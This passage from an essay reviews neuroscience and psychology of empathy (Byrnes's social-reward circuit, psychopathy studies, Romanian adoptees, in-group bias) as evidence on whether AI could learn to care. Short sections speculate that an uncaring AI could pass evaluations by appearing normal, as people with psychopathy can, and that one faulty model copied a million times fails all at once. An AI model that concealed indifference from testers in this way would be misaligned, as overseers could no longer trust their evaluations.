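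People may use the same brain machinery to simulate another person's feelings as to have their own, but that doesn't determine how they react to what they simulate. A commenter on Byrnes's essay described beating a slightly stronger player at a strategy game with a last-minute comeback, vividly imagining the opponent's dismay, and chuckling. Byrnes accepts that thoughts of one's own happiness and of a friend's happiness activate some of the same neurons, and that this overlap in meaning lasts even though learning soon gives the two thoughts different values. He suspects that evolution used the overlap as one part of a more specific mechanism.

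### Byrnes's circuit

Byrnes described such a mechanism in *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2024). It is meant to explain how the steering part of Lucy's brain, which has no access to the concept of Anna, could reward her for Anna's happiness. He divides the problem into steps:

1. *Detecting a person.* When an inborn circuit picks up a rough cue such as a face or a voice, it switches on a general signal in the hypothalamus or brainstem which means, in effect, that Lucy is attending to another person.
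2. *Extending the signal to thoughts.* Predictors in the learning part of the brain discover which of Lucy's thoughts tend to occur together with that signal. They can then switch it on themselves when she merely thinks of Anna.
3. *Setting aside her own feelings.* Normally the cortex's picture of what Lucy is feeling has to match the signals from her body. For a fraction of a second, the person signal reduces her attention to those signals. The picture then settles on whatever feeling best fits the rest of her thoughts, which are about Anna.
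4. *Reading the feeling.* Another predictor has learned, from Lucy's own body, which patterns in the cortex go with pleasure, pain or stress. It now reads Anna's apparent feeling as if it were Lucy's and reports it to the steering part.
5. *Turning it into a reward.* The steering part receives a report of displeasure while the person signal is on, so it treats the displeasure as someone else's. If another inborn setting marks Anna as a friend, Lucy gets a penalty. A report of pleasure would give her a reward. For someone marked as an enemy, the circuit reverses the sign.

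Byrnes calls the rewards and penalties a person gets from a friend's feelings Sympathy Reward. The steering part of the brain doesn't need to understand why Anna is upset. If she has lost a saxophone, it can't represent the saxophone, but it has its own signals for pain, pleasure and arousal. On this account, inborn social drives can respond directly to what other people seem to feel, but not to what they see or think.

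The circuit also prevents the correction that removed Lucy's empathy in the toy calculation. In Byrnes's design, the predictor that reads feelings learns only while Lucy is paying attention to her own body, not while she is thinking about Anna. Anna's injuries would therefore never count as failed predictions, and the weight *a* would stay at −0.5. The steering part can then use the intact echo of Anna's feeling to give Lucy a real penalty each time she thinks that Anna is suffering. This keeps her desire for Anna to be well from fading.

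*Social drives 1* explains why this works even when Anna is far away. If a brain gave a penalty only for a spider in plain view, a man could close his eyes and feel better, and he would gradually learn that hidden spiders are harmless. Byrnes thinks the brain avoids this by feeding the output of some learned predictors into the reward, so that the thought of a nearby spider triggers a real penalty. In the same way, if Lucy hears by phone that Anna is in hospital, the news can produce a penalty, so Lucy's concern doesn't depend on seeing Anna's face.

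How much Lucy minds also depends on how important Anna seems to her. Byrnes proposes that the response is stronger or weaker depending on how much Lucy's arousal jumps when she notices someone. He feels friendly towards both his neighbour and his boss, for example, but reacts more strongly to his boss's feelings because more is at stake. Ordinary learning could partly determine the friend setting, for instance by shifting it towards "friend" when someone repeatedly brings good things. Shard theory would then help explain how the lunches with Anna made her a friend, while Byrnes's inborn circuit would explain why a friend's feelings matter to Lucy.

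Byrnes is much more confident about the early steps than the later ones. He thinks the evidence is very good for the inborn detectors and for the predictors that extend them to thoughts, and he feels good about the claim that people briefly lose attention to their own bodies. He calls his account of the particular social drives speculative and "oversimplified at best". Nobody has found the neurons for the person signal or the friend setting. He suggests that researchers could look for them by finding an inborn face detector, tracing which cells it sends signals to and testing those cells one at a time.

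Until someone does this, the main support for the circuit is that it fits everyday experience and what neuroscientists know about the brain's general layout. This is fairly weak evidence, because Byrnes designed the circuit to explain those experiences and has revised it when it didn't. He used to think that people want someone's approval in proportion to how much they admire that person, and now thinks the desire depends on how important the encounter feels. In June 2026 he wrote in a note added to an older essay, *Valence & Liking / Admiring*, that very little of it still seemed worth reading. These revisions suggest that everyday experience could fit several different circuits, though they don't count against the current version.

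### When the other person is thinking about you

Byrnes noticed that the same circuit would also make people want to be liked. Few things catch Lucy's attention as strongly as Anna turning to look her in the eye. At that moment Lucy's brain is especially sensitive to what Anna feels, and Anna is probably thinking about Lucy. If Anna looks pleased, Lucy gets a reward, which Byrnes calls Approval Reward, and credit assignment links it to Anna being pleased with her. Someone calling Lucy's name has the same effect as eye contact.

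Byrnes doesn't find that the kindest people he knows also crave approval the most, though we might expect this if one circuit produces both rewards. He suggests that the balance between sympathy and wanting approval depends on what usually sets the circuit off. Someone who reacts to direct eye contact but hardly to a voice across the room would mostly learn to want approval. Someone who reacts to every passing person but finds eye contact overwhelming would learn more sympathy, and he thinks this describes many autistic people. He also predicts that thrill-seekers, whose arousal is usually low, care more about status relative to compassion, though he says he hasn't checked.

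Approval Reward could help explain why people care about fairness. Suppose Lucy's friends despise cheats. She can get a small reward just by imagining how they would see her if she divided something fairly, so she may divide it fairly even when nobody is watching. This might also give her a reason to refuse an unfair advantage, and could help explain why children learn to refuse one in some societies but not in others.

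However, a reward for approval doesn't favour fairness over other rules. Byrnes thinks he would probably believe genocide was wonderful if the people he respects did, and that the same goes for hopping backwards on one foot. He describes other innate drives as gently pushing a society's rules towards things people already like, such as avoiding pain and spending time with friends.

It is also unclear whether concern that comes from wanting approval counts as care. Byrnes asked Barnett about a man who comes to think genocide is terrible because his friends do, then writes to politicians about the killing of an ethnic group he has never met. Barnett replied that most such people do care about the victims somewhat, but that few would give up much to help them. His answer makes sense if we separate a value from the reward that taught it. Someone can learn through years of approval to want strangers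 to be safe, and afterwards want it for the strangers' sake. The test is whether the man would still want the victims to be safe if his friends stopped caring. Byrnes's view that desires need continuing support from reward gives some reason to doubt that the man would.

### Anna's welfare and Anna's mood

Sympathy Reward depends on how Anna seems to feel. When Anna is miserable, Lucy can stop the penalty by helping her, but also by avoiding her or convincing herself that Anna is fine, neither of which does Anna any good. In the discussion of Millidge's essay, one commenter said that watching how hamburger meat is made would probably put them off their burger, but they like burgers, so they don't think about it. Empathy that people can avoid so easily gives them no motive to look for suffering they could relieve.

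Byrnes agrees that this is a serious problem, and says the real puzzle is why people ever pay attention to a suffering friend. He suggests several reasons. People enjoy thinking of themselves as someone others would admire for being compassionate. Anxiety can force them to think about a friend's troubles again. Love and a general drive to think about other people may also help, though he hasn't worked out how they work. If he is right, Sympathy Reward alone wouldn't reliably produce care, and a developer who copied only that part of the human system might get an AI that was very good at not noticing suffering.

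Even when Lucy pays attention, making Anna feel better can conflict with what Anna wants. If Anna is struggling with a novel that means a great deal to her, Sympathy Reward gives Lucy some reason to talk her out of it. Byrnes points out that it would even favour slipping a magical antidepressant into an unhappy person's drink. Approval Reward discourages this, because the person would be furious if they found out, and he thinks it usually outweighs Sympathy Reward. On this view, ordinary kindness depends on a balance between the two rewards, and neither would be safe alone.

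Turner and Byrnes would give different reasons for a person's loyalty to someone who can no longer return it. A woman who visits her father in the late stages of dementia gets few smiles and no thanks, and he forgets her visits within minutes. Turner could explain her visits in the same way as the earlier example of the father who refuses the pill. She acts on what she already cares about, and doesn't need a new reward each time. Byrnes could say that she is still rewarded, because she enjoys seeing her father comfortable and imagining how proud of her he would once have been. Her visits alone can't show which of them is right, but it would help to know whether she would keep coming if those thoughts stopped giving her any pleasure or relief.

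## Psychopathy, early neglect and brain injury

We can also learn what produces care by studying people who grew up without something it usually depends on. The argument's third premise is that a crude innate reward produces care through learning within a lifetime. If so, people should care less about others when the reward is weak, when their childhood gives them little to learn from, or when an injury stops the brain from learning properly.

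People like these can also help decide between two explanations of why children become kind, which Byrnes distinguished in *Thoughts on “AI is easy to control” by Pope & Belrose*. In the first, inborn drives make children kind, and in the second, adults shape them through rewards and punishments. Seth Herd, who agreed with Byrnes that innate drives are critical, thought sociopaths with normal upbringings were compelling evidence of a genetic cause. Such cases count against the second explanation in its simplest form, but they can't show whether genes, an unnoticed injury or something else made the difference.

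### What psychopathy is and how common it is

Psychopathy is a personality pattern marked by a lack of remorse and of concern for others. In the 1940s, the psychiatrist Hervey Cleckley described it as a lack of emotion, including an inability to love, behind an appearance of normality and good intelligence. He did not think all psychopaths were criminals, but researchers now usually measure psychopathy with the Psychopathy Checklist-Revised, which the psychologist Robert Hare developed in prisons. An assessor interviews the person, reads their files and scores 20 items from 0 to 2. The usual threshold is 30 points out of 40.

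This threshold doesn't show directly whether someone cares about other people. Only four items (lack of remorse, shallow emotions, callousness and failure to accept responsibility) make up the checklist's emotional part, and together they are worth at most 8 points. Other items cover things like juvenile delinquency and breaking parole. A man who cares about nobody but has always kept a job and obeyed the law could score far below 30. In principle, a man could score zero on the four emotional items and still get 32 points from the rest, although this would be very unusual because people who score high on some items tend to score high on the others.

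Sanz-García, Gesteira and colleagues (2021), in *Prevalence of Psychopathy in the General Adult Population*, combined 15 studies covering 11,497 people outside prisons and clinics. Their estimates depended heavily on the measure and on whom the studies recruited:

| Measure or group | Estimated share with psychopathy | 95 percent confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| All samples | 4.5% | 1.6–7.9% |
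| Hare's checklist or a version of it | 1.2% | 0–3.7% |
| Other measures, mostly questionnaires | 5.4% | 1.9–9.5% |
| Ordinary community samples | 1.9% | 0–5% |
| University students | 8.1% | 5.7–10.6% |
| Employees of certain organisations | 12.9% | 3.2–24.7% |

The last figure comes from only three studies with 668 people in total, so it is weak evidence about managers or office workers in general. By comparison, about 16 percent of male prisoners and 10 percent of female prisoners in Hare's North American reference samples reached the threshold.

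Some of the same researchers later produced lower figures. In *Prevalence of psychopathy in a community sample of Spanish adults*, Sanz-García, Peña Fernández and colleagues (2022) applied six definitions of psychopathy to personality questionnaires from 682 people and estimated its prevalence at about 0.55 percent, or roughly four people in the sample. However, psychology students had recruited the participants from their own relatives and friends. People who care about nobody may have fewer friends to invite them, so the study could easily have missed some.

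Most evidence also suggests that psychopathic traits vary by degree, like height, so any percentage depends on where researchers set the threshold. These figures fit the claim that nearly all adults care about someone, but they don't measure how many do, because some people above the threshold may love their children and some below it may care about nobody.

### How a missing reaction to distress could prevent care

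In 1995 the psychologist James Blair proposed an explanation of psychopathy that closely resembles the third premise. He started from the observation that a dog often stops attacking when its opponent bares its throat. Blair suggested that people have a similar inborn "violence inhibition mechanism" that responds to signs of distress such as a sad face or crying.

Suppose a four-year-old, Tom, hits his sister and she cries. The crying triggers the mechanism, so Tom feels uneasy and stops. After this has happened several times, he begins to feel uneasy at the thought of hitting her. He has learned to dislike hurting people, although the inborn mechanism responded only to crying. Now suppose that her crying doesn't make Tom's cousin Jack uneasy. Jack can learn that hitting gets him into trouble, but when no adult is around, nothing makes the thought of it unpleasant. He is like Lucy in the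 earlier toy calculation of empathy, but without the innate penalty for another person's distress. However intelligent he was, experience would teach him to treat that distress as harmless to himself.

Blair's mechanism mainly explains why people avoid harming others, which is only part of caring about them. A person could hate making anyone cry and still do nothing for a sick friend. The mechanism is also cruder than Byrnes's proposed circuit, because it responds to outward signs of distress and doesn't require an estimate of what the other person feels.

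In 1997 Blair and colleagues tested the idea by showing pictures to 18 men with psychopathy and 18 comparison men while measuring changes in the sweat on their hands. The men with psychopathy responded less to pictures of people in distress, but about as much as the comparison men to threatening and neutral pictures. This suggests a specific weakness in responding to others' distress rather than a general lack of emotion.

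Another of Blair's tests has held up less well. Children as young as four usually say that talking in class would be fine if the teacher allowed it, but that hitting someone would still be wrong. The ten offenders with psychopathy whom Blair tested did not draw this distinction, but they called both kinds of act wrong even with permission, perhaps to make a good impression. Eyal Aharoni and colleagues (2012) removed that incentive by telling 109 prisoners in advance that most people considered half of the listed acts wrong even without a rule against them. The prisoners' total psychopathy scores did not predict how well they picked out those acts, though their scores on the emotional part of the checklist partly did. Many people with psychopathy therefore seem to know what others consider wrong, a human example of judging moral questions well without caring about the answers.

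### Empathy on request

Some people with psychopathy may be able to share others' feelings but rarely do so unless asked. Harma Meffert and colleagues (2013) scanned the brains of 18 offenders with psychopathy in Groningen and compared them with 26 other men. According to Medical Xpress' *Brain research shows psychopathic criminals do not lack empathy* (2013), the participants first watched short films of one hand touching another in a loving, painful, rejecting or neutral way. The researchers told them only to watch as they would watch a favourite film. They then showed the participants the same films again and asked them to feel what one of the people was feeling. Finally, the researchers touched or slapped the participants' own hands to find the brain regions that responded to their own experiences.

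During the first viewing, those regions were less active in the offenders than in the comparison group. When the researchers asked for empathy, most of the difference disappeared. Meffert's colleague Christian Keysers concluded that people with psychopathy have an empathy switch that is off by default, as Yandell reported in *Getting Psychopaths to Empathize*. In their later article *Dissociating the ability and propensity for empathy*, Keysers and Gazzola distinguished being able to empathise from tending to do it, and suggested that the tendency might better predict whether someone will make sacrifices to help.

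The review *Cognitive Empathy in Subtypes of Antisocial Individuals* considers this interpretation somewhat speculative because the findings concerned only brain activity. A man told to imagine pain in a hand might activate his own pain regions without caring that anyone else was hurt. The experiment also did not test whether offenders turn empathy on and off in everyday life.

If Keysers is right, though, people with psychopathy may lack something that makes other people's feelings matter to them without prompting. That would fit Byrnes's concern that people can avoid the discomfort of sympathy by not thinking about a friend's suffering. It would also make empathy hard to test, because a person may empathize when an examiner asks them to but not otherwise.

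### Does psychopathy involve a lack of empathy at all?

Many researchers regard psychopathy as the clearest example of an empathy disorder. *Psychopathic callousness and perspective taking in pain processing* links the empathy deficit more to callousness and emotional coldness than to psychopathy as a whole. But a 2025 review by Rasmus Rosenberg Larsen and colleagues, summarised in Palo Alto University's *When Does a Man Become a Monster?*, challenges the link between psychopathy and empathy. The review covered 66 studies of 5,711 people assessed with versions of Hare's checklist. Of the 1,672 results, 1,490 (89 percent) showed no statistically significant relationship between the two.

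That percentage is weaker evidence against a deficit than it first appears. If there were no relationship and each test had the usual 5 percent false-positive rate, about 84 results would have been significant, but 182 were. Small studies also miss real differences. With 20 people in each group, a study would fail to detect a difference of half a standard deviation about two-thirds of the time. But if small samples were the reason studies missed a real deficit, larger studies should find it more often, and Larsen and colleagues found the opposite. In the high-powered studies, 89 percent of results were nonsignificant, compared with 81 percent in the low-powered ones. They suspect that flexible analyses produced many of the positive findings.

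The tests may also fail to measure whether people care about others. Many asked participants to name the emotion on a face, which a skilled con artist should do well. Others asked them to describe their own empathy, which a dishonest person could easily exaggerate. Most participants were offenders, so those with high and low psychopathy scores might differ little if both groups had less empathy than average. The review therefore gives good reason to doubt that people with psychopathy can't recognise feelings, but somewhat less reason to think that they care as much as anyone else.

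The brain evidence is just as disputed. Blair later named the amygdala, a region involved in learning from emotional events, as a partial cause of the weak response to distress. *A Systematic Literature Review of Neuroimaging of Psychopathic Traits* concludes that the main features of psychopathy seem to go with abnormalities in brain systems involved in emotion. But the meta-analysis *Functional neural correlates of psychopathy* found no evidence of reduced amygdala activity across a variety of tasks, and found more activity overall, though it notes that some parts of the amygdala might be overactive and others underactive. Deming, Griffiths and colleagues (2024), in *Psychopathy and medial frontal cortex*, reviewed another region often linked to psychopathy and found mostly null results.

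One reason for the disagreement may be selective citation. *Is the Psychopathic Brain an Artifact of Coding Bias?* found that reviews of brain structure mentioned null results less often than the original studies did. Larsen, in *The Neuroscience of Psychopathy Has a Spin Problem*, argues that scans have given the diagnosis more scientific authority than their results justify, including in court. The critics are not entirely independent, since Larsen, Stephanie Griffiths and Jarkko Jalava worked on both the empathy review and the frontal cortex review. But their objection is serious for the argument about AI. Psychopathy would be good evidence for an innate reward if researchers could show that psychopathic people lacked it, but so far they have not found a reliable difference in the brain.

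### Inherited risk

Twin studies can test for an inherited influence without identifying the circuit behind it. They usually examine children's callous-unemotional traits, such as a lack of guilt, shallow emotions and little concern for others' feelings. As *The anatomy of empathy* explains, psychiatrists now apply the label "limited prosocial emotions" to the subgroup of children with serious behaviour problems who have these traits.

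Identical twins share essentially all their genes, while fraternal twins share about half of the genes that vary between people. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that researchers pick out callous children who score 10 points above average. Their identical twins average 7 points above average, and their fraternal twins 4. On the usual assumptions, doubling the gap between the two kinds of twin gives the genetic contribution:

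Genes: 2 × (0.7 − 0.4) = 0.6

Shared surroundings: 0.7 − 0.6 = 0.1

Everything else: 1 − 0.7 = 0.3

Essi Viding and colleagues (2005) applied a method of this kind to teachers' ratings of 3,687 pairs of seven-year-old twins in England and Wales. Among the most callous tenth, genes accounted for 67 percent of the difference from the average child, and the twins' shared surroundings accounted for almost none. Among children with serious antisocial behaviour, genes explained 81 percent of the behaviour in those who also had callous-unemotional traits, but 30 percent in those who did not. The 67 percent figure is at the high end of twin-study estimates for callous-unemotional traits, which ranged from 36 to 67 percent in a 2019 review by Ashlee Moore and colleagues.

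These results support Byrnes's first story more than his second. If ordinary differences in parenting largely determined whether children cared about others, two children in the same home should resemble each other even when they share fewer genes. But twin studies only explain differences between children. Nearly every child in the study had someone who fed them, talked to them and responded when they cried, so the study couldn't detect whether all children need this to become caring. Genes can also act through other people. A baby who rarely smiles may receive less affection, and the twin calculation would count the effects as genetic.

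Adoption studies separate the effects of genes and upbringing more clearly. Luke Hyde and colleagues (2016) followed 561 families who had adopted a child soon after birth. Children whose biological mothers had a history of antisocial behaviour showed more callous-unemotional behaviour at 27 months, even though they had little or no contact with those mothers. This inherited risk predicted the child's behaviour less strongly when the adoptive mother often praised and encouraged the child, and no longer predicted it at high levels of praise and encouragement.

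This is evidence that both genes and parenting matter, because the biological mother had almost no part in raising the child and the adoptive mother had given the child no genes. However, a difference in pregnancy, such as smoking or stress, might explain some of the apparent genetic effect, and some of the apparent effect of praise might arise because affectionate toddlers are easier to praise. A toddler who doesn't seem sorry is also very different from an adult with psychopathy. A study of identical twins by Rebecca Waller and colleagues (2018) strengthens the case that parenting itself matters. When parents treated one twin more harshly or less warmly than the other, that twin tended to have more callous-unemotional traits. The twins' shared genes could not explain the difference, although the more difficult twin may have provoked the harsher treatment.

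Hyde's result suggests that AI developers might be able to make up for a slightly wrong reward with good training. But the adopted children presumably had weaker versions of the usual drives, and praise could work only because they already wanted it. The study doesn't show how praise would affect a learner with no social drives.

### Growing up without a family

When Romania's communist government fell in December 1989, staff in the country's institutions were leaving many young children hungry, dirty and alone in their cots for most of the day. The English and Romanian Adoptees study compared 165 children adopted from Romania by British families, most of them from these institutions, with 52 children adopted within Britain. The Romanian children's ages when they left depended largely on when the government fell, not on how healthy or sociable they were, so later differences are easier to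 attribute to the length of their deprivation.

Edmund Sonuga-Barke and colleagues (2017) found that, as young adults, the adoptees who had spent less than six months in an institution had about as few problems as the British adoptees. Those who had stayed longer were more likely to have autistic-like symptoms, poor attention and what psychiatrists call disinhibited social engagement. As children, for example, some would readily walk off with a stranger. Their early experience may have disturbed the usual preference for particular people without removing their interest in people generally. About a fifth of those who had stayed longer had no such problems at any age the researchers tested.

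Robert Kumsta and colleagues (2012) studied the adoptees at age 15 and found no link between severe early deprivation and callous-unemotional traits. This fits Byrnes's first story well, since the children had missed most of what parents usually provide during the first months or years of life. But they then grew up in families, so the result may mean that concern for others can develop late, not that it can develop without caregivers.

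The Bucharest Early Intervention Project in Romania randomly assigned 136 young children from institutions either to foster families or to the usual care. When Kathryn Humphreys and colleagues (2015) tested them at about age 12, the children who had begun life in institutions had, on average, more callous-unemotional traits than other children from the same city. Boys assigned to foster care had fewer of these traits than boys assigned to the usual care, but the researchers found no such benefit for girls. The benefit for boys seemed to depend on how well caregivers had responded to their distress, not on general warmth.

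Because the researchers assigned children at random, inherited differences are unlikely to explain the boys' improvement. Upbringing can therefore affect callousness in cases of severe neglect, even though twin studies find that ordinary differences between homes matter little. Tomato plants need water, but if every plant in a greenhouse gets enough, differences in their size may come mostly from their seeds. The inborn drives may be similar, since they seem to work in a wide range of families but not in every environment. A developer who copied them would still need to find out which parts of a childhood they depend on.

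### Early brain injury

In 1999 Steven Anderson and colleagues described two young adults whose prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, had been damaged before they were 16 months old. One, a 20-year-old woman, had been run over by a vehicle at 15 months. The other, a 23-year-old man, had had a brain tumour removed at three months. Both grew up in stable homes with educated parents, and their siblings were socially well adjusted. Both had normal intelligence by standard tests.

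The woman stole from her family and other children, lied constantly and had no lasting friendships. She had a baby at 18 and paid little attention to its needs. The man also lied and stole, and neglected a child he fathered. Neither showed much guilt. People who suffer similar injuries as adults often behave badly too, but they can usually explain what they ought to do. These two could not, and reasoned about moral problems mostly in terms of avoiding punishment, as young children do.

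This suggests that the prefrontal cortex helps people to acquire moral values as well as to act on them. Byrnes places it in the part of the brain that learns, so the patients' innate rewards may have been intact while their ability to learn from them was damaged. Good parents and normal intelligence did not make up for the damage.

However, there were only two patients, and they came to the researchers' attention partly because of their behaviour. People with similar injuries who became kind adults would be less likely to end up in such a study. Both patients were also impulsive and did badly at tasks that required learning from penalties, so they may have had trouble learning from consequences of any kind. Bradley Taber-Thomas and colleagues (2014) later did a more systematic study, though it measured only judgements. They found that people who had injured the same area while growing up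 were more willing than others to approve of selfish acts that harmed someone.

### Fragile or robust?

These cases support a weak form of the third premise. Inherited differences, severe neglect and early injury can each make people care less, so intelligence doesn't produce care by itself. A clever child who lacks the right reactions to other people doesn't acquire those reactions by reasoning. He may learn exactly what hurts people and use it to get what he wants.

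But most people come to care about others, despite wide variation in their genes and upbringing. Any two unrelated people differ at roughly one in every thousand letters of DNA, or about 3 million letters. Families differ too, and most children experience some illness, loss or unfair treatment. If coming to care required exactly the right genes and upbringing, far more than a few percent of people would have psychopathy.

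Whether this should reassure a developer depends on how their mistakes would compare with human variation. Natural selection has removed many of the genetic variants that badly disrupt social behaviour, so the 3 million differences between two people are not a random sample of possible changes. It has also had a very long time to make brain development tolerate the variants that remain. A programmer's first attempt at a social reward would not have gone through this process, so an AI trained on it may not tolerate the programmer's mistakes as well as people tolerate genetic differences.

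It is also unclear how large a change separates a person with psychopathy from everyone else. Twin studies show that genes matter, but not whether a few genes disable one circuit or thousands each have a slight effect. If psychopathy comes from one missing reaction, as Blair proposed, a single error might produce an AI that cared about nobody. Moderate errors might instead produce an AI that cared somewhat less than most people do, if psychopathy is the far end of a continuous range.

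### One failure copied many times

Even a process that succeeds 99 percent of the time could be dangerous for AI, because developers copy a trained model. Suppose each person has an independent 1 percent chance of growing up not caring about others, which is close to the estimate from Hare's checklist. Nobody knows the equivalent figure for AI, which may be much higher or lower. In a city of a million people, about 10,000 would not care about others. The other 990,000 can lock their doors, warn each other, pass laws and employ police.

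Now suppose that a developer trains one model with a 1 percent chance of lacking care and runs a million copies of it. The average number of uncaring copies is still 10,000, but that outcome will never happen:

| | Average number without care | Most likely outcome | Chance that all lack care |
|---|---|---|---|
| A million people, each with an independent 1 percent risk | 10,000 | About 10,000 lack care | Effectively zero |
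| A million copies of one model with a 1 percent risk | 10,000 | None lack care | 1 percent |

There is a 99 percent chance that every copy cares about others, which is higher than the share of people who do in any human city. But there is a 1 percent chance that no copy cares, and then there would be none to restrain the others. If the copies hold a great deal of power, that outcome matters most, and an average does not show it.

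Using several models would help only if they failed for different reasons. If five models each had an independent 1 percent risk of not caring about others, the chance that all five would fail is 0.01⁵, or 1 in 10 billion. But if half of each model's risk came from a flaw they all shared, such as a mistake in how developers measure kindness, that chance would be at least 0.5 percent, or 50 million times higher. Developers who use similar data and methods may be closer to the second case.

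The comparison somewhat overstates how independent human failures are, since a famine or a war can harm a whole generation of children at once. Copying also has an advantage, because a developer can test one model much more thoroughly than anyone could test a million people, and can correct every copy when a fault is found. How much this helps depends on whether testing reveals the fault, and psychopathy suggests that it might not. People with psychopathy can seem charming and normal, and many can say what is right or show signs of empathy when asked.

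Copies might also stop being identical. In the discussion of his essay, Byrnes imagined that employers could instantly clone an adult. He thought they would mostly clone someone generally capable and conscientious, then expect each clone to learn its own job, because no catalogue could include an expert in every combination of skills an employer might need. If future AI systems keep learning on the job like this, their values may diverge over the years. Some copies of a caring model could stop caring, and some copies of an uncaring one might conceivably improve. The developer's original test would apply to every copy on the first day, but would become less reliable as each one learned from its own work.

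## Strangers, rival groups and power

Even people with ordinary social instincts and good upbringings don't care about everyone equally. A child learns to care about a few people she sees every day, who can thank her, scold her or stop playing with her. As an adult she may make decisions that affect strangers on another continent, rivals, or employees who can't easily object. The argument from human kindness depends on care being robust, so it matters whether people still care about others in situations like these.

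### Distance and number

Americans gave about $557 billion to charity in 2023, according to the annual report *Giving USA*, but only about 5 percent went to international causes. That share doesn't directly measure how much donors care about people abroad, because some doubt that foreign aid works and many feel they owe something to their own church or university. But a dollar buys far more food in Malawi than in Massachusetts, so people who cared equally about everyone would probably send more of their money abroad.

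People are also insensitive to how many others need help. In 1992 William Desvousges and colleagues asked people how much they would pay for nets to stop migrating birds from drowning in oil ponds. Some heard that the nets would save 2,000 birds a year, some 20,000 and some 200,000. Their average offers were $80, $78 and $88 respectively.

This makes sense if the amount people offer to pay depends on how they feel. They imagine much the same exhausted bird covered in oil whether they are told about 2,000 birds or 200,000. Byrnes's Sympathy Reward presumably has the same limitation, because it responds to the thought of someone suffering, and nobody can think about three million people one by one.

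Charities often get around this by showing donors a single child. In the 1980s, Americans sent over $700,000 to help "Baby Jessica", a toddler who had fallen into a well in Texas. Psychologists call this readiness to help a particular person the identifiable victim effect. In *Sympathy and callousness*, Small, Loewenstein and Slovic (2006) tested it on 121 people at a university in Pennsylvania. They paid each person five one-dollar bills for an unrelated survey, then gave them a letter inviting them to donate some of the money to Save the Children. Some letters gave statistics, such as the three million children affected by food shortages in Malawi. Others had a photograph and short description of one little girl. People gave an average of $1.17 after reading the statistics and $2.83 after reading about the girl.

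Half of the participants first read a short lesson on how people react more strongly to individuals than to statistics. These participants gave $1.36 for the girl and $1.26 in response to the statistics. The lesson made their giving more consistent, but only by making them less generous to the girl. In another experiment, with 159 people, Small and colleagues added the statistics to the girl's story, and the average gift fell from $2.38 to $1.43.

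Other researchers have had trouble finding the effect. *Sympathy and callousness*, an entry in FORRT's online record of replications, lists one attempt to repeat the work, by Maximilian Maier and colleagues, as a failure. They found that the type of victim explained at most about 0.3 percent of the variation in donations. However, their participants only said what they would give, whereas the people in Pennsylvania had real money to give.

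Maier and colleagues also reanalysed 41 earlier results and estimated an average effect close to zero after correcting for journals' tendency to publish positive findings. Replication Index's *Closer to Zero Does Not Mean Closer to the Truth* criticises their statistical method because it can pull estimates of real effects towards zero. The identifiable victim effect may therefore exist in some settings, but it is probably much weaker than the original experiment suggested.

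The insensitivity to number seems more solid, and one of the failed replications supports it. In that study, 1,835 Americans read about either one sick child or eight, and in both cases a drug costing $500,000 in total would save everyone. Participants did not offer reliably more to save eight children than to save one.

### Rats and strangers

Concern also depends on who the victim is. *Pro-social behavior in rats is modulated by social experience* (Ben-Ami Bartal, Rodgers and colleagues, 2014) tested whether rats would free a trapped rat from a clear plastic tube that opened only from outside. The free rats were all Sprague-Dawleys, a white laboratory strain. The trapped rats were either Sprague-Dawleys or Long-Evans rats, which have black heads and shoulders. Each free rat had a one-hour session a day for 12 days, or 13 if it had grown up with the other strain. In the tests with strangers,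 a different rat was trapped each day. The researchers counted how many free rats learned to open the door.

| Free rat's experience | Trapped rat | Rats that learned to open the door |
|---|---|---|
| Lived with its own strain | Sprague-Dawley cagemate | 6 of 8 |
| Lived with its own strain | Sprague-Dawley stranger | 10 of 12 |
| Lived with its own strain | Long-Evans stranger | 4 of 16 |
| Shared a cage with a Long-Evans rat | That same rat | 5 of 7 |
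| Had earlier spent two weeks with a Long-Evans rat | Long-Evans stranger | 8 of 12 |
| Grew up with Long-Evans rats from birth | Long-Evans stranger | 5 of 8 |
| Grew up with Long-Evans rats from birth | Sprague-Dawley stranger | 1 of 8 |

Sprague-Dawley rats that grew up in Long-Evans litters mostly ignored strangers of their own strain, so the preference isn't simply for genetic relatives. Only one freed a Sprague-Dawley, and it was the only one that had been with another Sprague-Dawley pup after its eyes had opened. Two weeks with a single Long-Evans rat was enough to make most rats help others of that strain. Human siblings similarly use living together in childhood as a cue to kinship. Some motive to help seems to be inborn, and experience seems to determine who gets helped.

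The groups were small and all male. The rats raised by another strain were also more anxious than the others, and without a comparison group of rats fostered within their own strain, the researchers could not tell whether fostering itself caused the anxiety. Critics of this kind of experiment have also argued that the free rat may simply want company, which would still be a preference for familiar kinds of rat but not care.

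Later evidence is mixed. The review *In search of prosociality in rodents* covers seven studies of strain and familiarity, four of which found an effect. In one, adult rats favoured their own group but adolescents did not.

### People and their groups

People can form groups on much weaker grounds than sharing a cage for two weeks. In 1971 Henri Tajfel and colleagues told schoolboys in Bristol that they preferred the paintings of either Klee or Kandinsky, then asked them to divide money between other boys, identified only by a number and a group. The boys favoured their own group, and often gave it less than they could have in order to keep it ahead of the other group. They had nothing to gain personally, since they never divided money for themselves.

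On average, though, the bias is modest. Daniel Balliet and colleagues (2014) combined 212 results from games in which people could cooperate with members of their own group or another, and found an average difference of about a third of a standard deviation. This means that a randomly chosen person dealing with their own group would be more cooperative than a randomly chosen person dealing with outsiders about 59 percent of the time. Most players were therefore willing to cooperate with outsiders, and they favored insiders mainly by being more generous to them. However, the groups were seldom at war, and the players seldom had reason to fear each other.

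### Enemies

Serious conflict can make people want others to suffer. Byrnes's proposed circuit would explain this, because its signal reverses sign for anyone marked as an enemy. In *Social drives 1*, he calls the reversed signal Schadenfreude Reward. If the enemy is also thinking about you, he calls it Provocation Reward and suggests that it makes people want to pick fights.

Two brain-imaging studies fit this idea. In 2006 Tania Singer and colleagues had 32 volunteers play a money game with two actors, one who played fairly and one who cheated. They then scanned the volunteers' brains while the actors received painful shocks. Men's brains showed much less of the usual response to another's pain when the cheat was shocked. Activity also rose in a region associated with reward, especially in men who said they wanted revenge. Women's responses changed much less, perhaps because the punishment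 was physical.

Grit Hein and colleagues (2010) tested male football fans, who could reduce another fan's pain by accepting some of it themselves. The men did this more often for supporters of their own club. Those whose reward regions responded more strongly to a rival fan's pain were less likely to help him. Neither study shows that a single mechanism in the brain switches between treating people as friends and as enemies. Activity in a region associated with reward can mean several things, and a separate circuit for revenge could produce much the same scans.

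If Byrnes is right about the switch, someone can go from friend to enemy without any change in the rest of the mechanism. In Rwanda in 1994, many killers attacked neighbours they had known for years, after politicians and radio broadcasts had persuaded them that those neighbours were enemies.

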